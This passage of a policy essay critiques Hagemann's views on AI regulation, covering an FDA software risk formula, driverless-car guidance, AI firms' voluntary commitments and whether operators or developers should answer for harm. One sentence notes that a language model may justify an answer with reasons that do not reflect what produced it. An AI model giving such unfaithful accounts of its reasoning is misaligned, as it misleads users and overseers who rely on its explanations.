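| The same program, wrong 77% of the time | 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.77 | 0.498 | Moderate |
| Lethal condition, half of users affected, never wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Moderate or high |
| Lethal condition, a tenth of users affected, wrong 40% of the time | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Moderate or high |

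A melanoma program that is wrong three times out of four would therefore reach patients without FDA review. A perfect program for a common lethal disease would get the same score as a program that is wrong 40 percent of the time about a rarer one.

The formula is wrong because it adds the three terms. Software does harm through its mistakes, so a program that makes none should score zero however deadly the disease. Multiplying the terms would give 0 for the perfect program and 1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the other. That would still cover only missed cases, and false alarms, which lead to needless treatment of healthy people, would need a separate term.

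Greenberg and Hagemann also scored melanoma's severity at 0.7, even though they defined 1 as a potentially lethal condition and described melanoma as potentially lethal. They appear to have averaged its survival rates, which are 99 percent with early detection and 40 percent with late detection. If so, they had the scale backwards, since a deadlier cancer would get a lower score. With a severity of 1, their program scores 0.36, which is moderate risk but still exempt from review.

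They calculated the error rate by subtracting the program's F1 score from 1. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number and suits rare diseases better than plain accuracy does, but it gives the two mistakes equal weight. Suppose 100 patients have melanoma. A program that misses ten of them and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of about 0.95, and so does one that finds all 100 and raises ten false alarms, though most patients would much prefer the second program.

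The company would also calculate its own score, using an error rate from its own tests, and those tests are what a reviewer would want to check. The *Guide* nevertheless repeated the formula in November and called it a better way to promote transparency and certainty.

### What the FDA concluded

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. According to the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law, and a new system would require legislation. The agency had only nine participants, because asking ten or more for the same information can require White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and it could not make them provide anything extra. It had also limited the pilot to only the approval route for new types of device, where any conditions it set would bind later companies selling similar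 products.

The FDA began its appraisals without fixed criteria and found the results too vague to guide its decisions. It concluded that any future scheme would have to define the criteria in advance, which was close to one of Greenberg and Hagemann's recommendations.

The findings count against their proposal to review only high-risk software. The FDA found that vetting a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also had not determined which low-risk devices could safely skip individual review. The FDA's risk categories differed from Niskanen's, but a formula that rated a melanoma program as low risk would have exempted many products the agency wanted to review. A 2018 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Precertification Pilot Program for Digital Health Software*, had already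 warned that the scheme might give developers less reason to study whether their products were safe and effective.

Al-Faruque (2022) pointed out in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that judging companies on their record would also tend to disadvantage new ones, as Greenberg and Hagemann had feared. The same article quotes Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for device companies, who had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the necessary authority. Thompson preferred another FDA idea, under which a developer gets advance approval for a plan describing how its AI will change. Congress wrote that idea into law in December 2022.

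The pilot shows that an agency can't waive a statute's requirements just because it has found a more flexible method, a limit of soft law that the *Guide* largely overlooks. Guidance can fill a gap where no statute applies, but a detailed statute has covered medical devices since 1976.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars came closer to Hagemann's model because no federal law required approval before sale. The Department of Transportation issued voluntary guidance in 2016, which the Niskanen Center supported provided the department dropped its proposal for new powers over cars before they were sold. Hagemann welcomed the second version in *Automated Driving Systems* (2017) and praised the third in *Three Cheers for Autonomous Vehicle Policy Guidance v3.0* (2018). In the third version, the department said it would no longer assume that a driver is human, and planned to update safety standards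 that made that assumption.

Binding duties followed in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Voluntary guidance could not have led to that penalty. The order still fits Hagemann's preference for acting after the event, because it requires companies to report information but lets them sell without approval.

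Congress has been much slower. *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a May 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, described a new SELF DRIVE Act as recently introduced in the House. Eight years earlier, Hagemann and his co-authors had written that a previous bill of that name had stalled. In *The Hard Law-Soft Law Nexus*, Marchant, Martins and Gupta (2026) examined public comments on driverless-car policy and found that about half of the respondents firmly favored hard law and half soft law. Many would accept a mixture, which the three also recommend.

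### Promises by AI developers

Developers of the most advanced AI have mostly governed themselves through public promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures on eight commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company may protect its weights well without describing how, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. But outsiders need disclosure to check whether a company has kept its promises and to hold it to them.

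A company can also change the arrangements that made people trust it. In 2016 Hagemann cited OpenAI's nonprofit status. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns in 2019, and in October 2025 turned it into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the board. Much of the restraint that survived depended on hard law, because the nonprofit had planned to give up control but dropped the idea after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities.

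In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause development. The FTC can act against a company that deceives customers about a promise, but that authority gives it little power over a company that openly withdraws the promise before breaking it. Competition makes withdrawal more likely, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind.

Voluntary action has also produced outside testing that no US statute required. METR has tested developers' models by agreement with them, including OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, though OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. Such testing can supply some of the public evidence that was missing when Wang and colleagues scored the companies. But METR has no legal right to test the models, so a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse access to the next model.

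## Who should answer for harm done by an algorithm, and which rules did he want removed?

Between 2016 and 2018, Hagemann developed the view that an algorithm's operator, the party that deploys it, should answer for any harm the algorithm does, rather than its developer. He also wanted the government to look for existing rules that hinder AI.

### From explanation to accountability

In *Why, Robot?*, Hagemann wrote that even researchers largely cannot understand the decisions of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Researchers can see the inputs and outputs, but not why one led to the other. He hoped that AI systems would learn to explain their decisions, and compared this to a parent asking a child about a tantrum. A scolding may stop the tantrum, but the parent has to know the cause to prevent the next one.

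The comparison has a weakness he didn't discuss. A child may give the wrong reason, and so may a machine. A language model today will readily justify an answer, but its justification may not describe what produced the answer.

By November 2017 he was more concerned with what regulators might demand. In their Wall Street Journal article, Levey and Hagemann called AI's complexity and opacity the biggest near-term challenge to human control and acceptance of it. They argued that reading the code would not solve this, because a network's reasoning lies in how its weights and structure interact. "Transparency sounds nice, but it's not necessarily helpful, and may be harmful," they wrote, as quoted in New and Castro's *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (2018).

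Hagemann recommended New and Castro's framework to the FTC in August 2018, as the agency prepared for a series of hearings. In *Hearing on Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century*, Hagemann (2018) urged it to hold "operators, not developers" accountable for the use of algorithms. He considered existing rules "more than adequate" for problems as they emerged.

Most of that filing is about privacy and online advertising. Hagemann blamed regulation for much of Europe's weakness in technology, noting that 15 of the 25 largest technology companies were American and only three were European. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied for only three months, so his case rested on earlier European rules. A count of companies can't separate the effect of those rules from that of investment or a large home market. He also cited a 2000 survey in which 96 percent of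 people shared their data when sharing was the default, twice as many as when they had to opt in. He saw the difference as a drawback of opt-in rules, but it is also a reason to doubt that people who never opt out have really agreed to share their data.

### The case against opening the system

Hagemann and his co-authors made their fullest case against algorithmic transparency in the *Policymaker's Guide*. They argued that inspecting a neural network would give consumers no information they could act on, and that government review of code before release would raise free speech problems. In the NSF filing, Hagemann added that such review would discourage companies from investing in proprietary AI.

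Some evidence supports the first argument. New and Castro report that when Reddit published part of the algorithm that ranks its posts, expert programmers disagreed publicly about what it did. They also warn that disclosure helps people game a system, as website owners did when they knew which features Google's search rankings rewarded. The most accurate models are often the hardest to interpret, so a rule requiring explanations may push companies towards less accurate ones.

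Hagemann's complaint about a double standard is weaker. He objected that critics wanted explanations from AI that nobody requires from people, but US law already requires people to explain some decisions. As New and Castro point out, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to explain why it turned down an application, whether a person or a program made the decision.

The *Guide* also defends algorithms against the charge of bias. The *Guide* distinguishes statistical bias, a systematic tendency to be wrong about the world, from unfairness, and argues that an accurate system may reveal prejudices that society had overlooked. This is a good point, but a system can reveal prejudices only if somebody sees its results. Hagemann's arguments are almost all about disclosing code, which is a different demand from disclosing results.

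### What the operator owes

In the *Guide*, algorithmic accountability also requires the operator to give a "non-technical, high-level explanation" of a decision. The NSF filing makes this explanation available "upon request" and suggests it might include a confidence interval, which indicates the uncertainty in the system's result, and a demonstration of procedural regularity, meaning that the operator applied the same process to everyone.

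Neither of these explains much. Someone refused a loan would learn that the bank's software was 90 percent confident and had treated other applicants the same way, but not whether the refusal was due to their income, debts or a mistake in their file. The *Guide* also says that explaining the exact reasons for a machine-learning decision is "functionally impossible", so it is unclear how much more an operator could explain.

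New and Castro conclude that a lender breaks the law if it can't explain why it refused a loan, so lenders can't use some opaque systems to make these decisions. Accountability therefore restricts the choice of technology more than Hagemann implies when he writes about technological neutrality.

### A refused loan

To show how a regulator would apply the idea, the *Guide* reproduces a flowchart by New and Castro under the title "The Regulator's Neural Network". Its first question is whether a consumer suffered an unfair injury. To answer it, Hagemann and his co-authors borrowed categories from Castro and McQuinn (2017), in *ITIF Filing to FTC on Informational Injury Workshop*. An informational injury is harm that comes from the exposure or misuse of personal data. The categories link four kinds of information to three kinds of injury, illustrated here with data a bank might hold:

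| Kind of information | Example at a bank | Likely injury |
|---|---|---|
| Observable: others can perceive it directly | A photograph of the applicant | Loss of privacy or reputation |
| Observed: a third party recorded it or the person supplied it | Payment history | Loss of privacy or reputation, or discrimination |
| Computed: someone inferred it from other data | Predicted chance of default | Discrimination |
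| Associated: it is attached to a person but doesn't describe them | Account number | Financial loss, for example through fraud |

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan without any human review, and the applicant suspects that it used their postcode as a stand-in for race. A regulator would work through the case as follows:

1. Was there an unfair injury? The software relied on a computed prediction, and the matching injury is discrimination, which the *Guide* defines to include using personal information to deny someone a loan.
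2. Could the bank verify that the software worked as intended? It might show test results, confidence measures or an outside audit of the code. If it had no such controls, it would face a heavier penalty.
3. Could the bank find and correct harmful results? It might have compared refusal rates between groups and investigated any gap. If it never looked, the regulator could again treat it as negligent.

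If the bank did well on the second and third questions and the applicant still suffered harm, New and Castro would have the regulator weigh that harm against the software's benefits. They take this test from the FTC's 1980 policy on unfair business practices. The heaviest penalties would go to operators that caused significant harm without adequate controls.

The last two questions are useful because they reward a bank for checking its own results, but the first is a problem. Castro and McQuinn's scheme also rates the potential for injury by how an organisation uses the data, and the *Guide* rates use without a human as "low" and use with a human as "high". Fully automated decisions, the main subject of the chapter, therefore get the lower rating. A refusal by software alone would count as less risky than the same refusal by a loan officer who had read the software's score.

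The ratings probably make sense for privacy, where the harm is often that another person sees something private. They don't suit decisions about applications, because a refused applicant is no better off if no person read the file. Software can also repeat a mistake across thousands of applications, as New and Castro acknowledge.

The borrowed categories also fail to cover physical harm. The *Guide* asserts that AI systems making real-world decisions must collect and use personal information, but a driverless car can hit a pedestrian without knowing anything about them. New and Castro's original framework is better suited to such cases. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, they suggested investigations like those that follow plane crashes, which produce safety recommendations even when nobody broke a rule.

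Hagemann and his co-authors preferred to leave such harms to the common law, which judges develop case by case, and did not want the chart to become law. They also advised Congress not to give the FTC rulemaking authority.

### Why exempt developers?

New and Castro argue that a biased algorithm does no harm until somebody uses it, just as holding a prejudice is legal but hiring on the basis of one is not. Operators choose where to use an algorithm and what to do with its output. If operators face penalties, they will demand better products, and developers will have to supply them.

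This works when the buyer can judge the product. A large bank can test a credit model and refuse a bad one, but a small employer that rents hiring software may be unable to examine the data behind it or repair the software. The developer is then the only party able to prevent the harm, and an exemption gives it less reason to try. When many operators use the same model, fixing a fault once at the source is also cheaper.

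The distinction also fails to separate the parties when one company both builds and runs a model. The companies that build the most advanced models usually run them too, which makes them operators by Hagemann's own definition. But harm can also occur during testing, before there is a customer to hold responsible.

### What EPIC and Upturn told the FTC

Two advocacy groups gave the FTC nearly the opposite advice in the same round of comments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018) argued that "secret algorithms are unfair and deceptive" because they conceal bias and deprive people of opportunities. It urged the agency to prohibit unfair algorithms and to seek new legal authority to require transparency. For example, it wanted the FTC to make public the secret formula behind the Universal Tennis Rating, which scores young athletes.

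Bogen, Rieke and Masuga wrote *How algorithmic decision tools impact consumer welfare* for Upturn, a group that works on technology and civil rights. They focused on online advertising and asked the FTC to encourage platforms to open all ads and targeting criteria to public scrutiny. They also pointed out that a platform's own algorithm can contribute to discrimination, independently of the advertiser's choices. For example, an employer might advertise a job to everyone, but the platform might show it mostly to men.

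The best reply to EPIC is that publishing code often fails to expose bias. New and Castro make this argument and name EPIC, and they are largely right about complex models. The argument is much weaker against Upturn, which asked for ads and targeting criteria, because anyone can compare who saw which job ad without understanding a neural network.

New and Castro also concede the main point behind both submissions. They describe a jobs site whose algorithm uses postcodes in a way that happens to favour one race, and admit that the public, the regulator and the operator may all fail to notice. Penalties after the event can't deal with harm that nobody detects. Their answer includes impact assessments by public agencies and open-source software in criminal justice. Hagemann and his co-authors left both out of their recommendations on accountability.

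The FTC returned to the argument over what counts as injury at a workshop in February 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits*. In comments with the Open Technology Institute, EPIC objected that the agency's idea of harm misses effects that are "diffuse, delayed, or structural", including discrimination.

### Precision regulation at IBM

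After he joined IBM, Hagemann accepted that developers should have duties. In January 2020, he and Leclerc called for "precision regulation", rules that vary with the risk of each use and the role of each company. They divided companies into providers, which contribute research and tools, and owners, which train or run the models in commercial use. Both kinds of company would assess a system's potential for harm and appoint a senior official for AI ethics. High-risk uses would need a detailed assessment that others could audit.

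Companies would also have to disclose when they use AI for sensitive decisions, keep records of their training data, and test for bias before and after deployment. Most of these duties apply before any harm occurs, and they cover companies that Hagemann wanted to exempt in 2018.

Hagemann also kept much of his earlier position. The essay, which IBM (2023) later reissued with slightly different wording, still rejects mandatory disclosure of source code and relies on existing discrimination law. It also proposes partial protection from liability for companies that follow recognised standards. It is ambiguous on bias testing, since it describes the tests as necessary but says governments can encourage them without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements".

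His use of polls changed too. In 2017 he had treated majority support for AI regulation as a sign of panic, but the reissued essay cites majority support, 60 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Europeans, as an argument for its proposals. It is hard to tell how far his own views had changed, because he was now writing for a company that sells AI and would have to follow the rules.

### Operators and developers in 2026

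US regulators now use their existing powers directly against developers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC was investigating possible consumer protection violations ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents"). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported Anthropic's warning that the investigation could change how it designs its models ("The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe"). This supports Hagemann's view that the FTC can act without a new AI statute, but it also shows that enforcement can reach decisions made during development.

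Hagemann underplayed the risk that an agency with broad powers could make contentious AI policy by reinterpreting an old law, so declining to pass new laws doesn't guarantee restraint. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, aimed partly at outputs distorted by "undisclosed ideological objectives". The free-market R Street Institute (2026) warned that this would amount to policing speech. The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2026), attacked the draft's claim that nondiscrimination laws restrict truthful speech, arguing that discrimination is conduct.

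Legislators have also placed duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, divide duties between a system's provider and whoever deploys it. That division is closer to Hagemann's position at IBM than to the one he took at Niskanen.

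### Clearing away old rules

The government's 2016 plan for AI research had seven strategies. In the NSF filing, Hagemann proposed adding an eighth, to identify rules and policies that "may hinder the research, deployment, and adoption of AI systems" in both government and the private sector. He noted that the law establishing OSTP already gives it the job of reviewing regulations that may interfere with desirable innovation.

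His example was the driverless car. In 1989 engineers at Carnegie Mellon University used a neural network to steer a vehicle along a road, and in the early 2000s the Pentagon's research agency held long-distance competitions for driverless vehicles. Hagemann argued that the government had helped pay for the technology but made no early effort to update safety standards written for human drivers. The Department of Transportation then had to revise its rules while the technology was changing quickly.

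His request that government now act early seems to conflict with his 2016 advice to stand back, but the two are consistent if the aim was simply to have fewer obstacles. They also fit his view that regulators know little about future technology, at least in easy cases. An official can see that a rule requiring a steering wheel will obstruct a car without one, even if nobody knows how the car will work.

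Deciding what to do about such a rule is harder, because it may still protect people. Hagemann applied a double standard of his own. He wanted new rules to rest on known harms, but an old rule would come under review if it merely "may hinder" AI. A review is less drastic than a repeal, so the lower bar is defensible if officials weigh what each rule achieves before removing it.

He also asked for changes to the third strategy, on AI's ethical, legal and social implications. The 2016 plan proposed training data that would show systems how to behave when values conflict. Hagemann doubted this was feasible and objected that researchers would have to settle ancient questions about justice. He wanted the strategy to cover remedies after the event as well, and a comparison of built-in ethics with "ethically-neutral design standards".

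Any such comparison should include remedies after harm occurs, but neutral design is difficult even in the loan example. A bank has to decide how many good borrowers to refuse to avoid one bad loan, which is a judgement about whose losses matter. His doubts about feasibility also look weaker now that developers routinely train language models to follow written principles, though his question about whose values they should follow remains open.

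The government published its revised plan in June 2019. It added an eighth strategy, but on partnerships between government and the private sector. The third strategy still emphasized designing ethical systems. Hagemann's proposal may have been a poor fit for a plan about research spending, a limit he had acknowledged. The idea had more success in a February 2019 executive order, which directed the White House budget office to advise agencies on reducing barriers to the use of AI.

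OSTP came much closer to his wording in September 2025, when it asked the public to identify federal rules that unnecessarily hinder the development, deployment or adoption of AI. Its request also covered statutes, which his proposed strategy did not mention. The similarity doesn't prove that he influenced OSTP, since its legal duty to review such rules predates both documents.

EPIC disputes the premise that regulation is what holds AI back. EPIC's *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*, which asked the FTC to write rules for the technology, attributes the spread of "unaccountable and untrustworthy AI tools" to a lack of effective regulation. On that view, a search for rules that hinder AI would miss the rules that ought to exist but don't.
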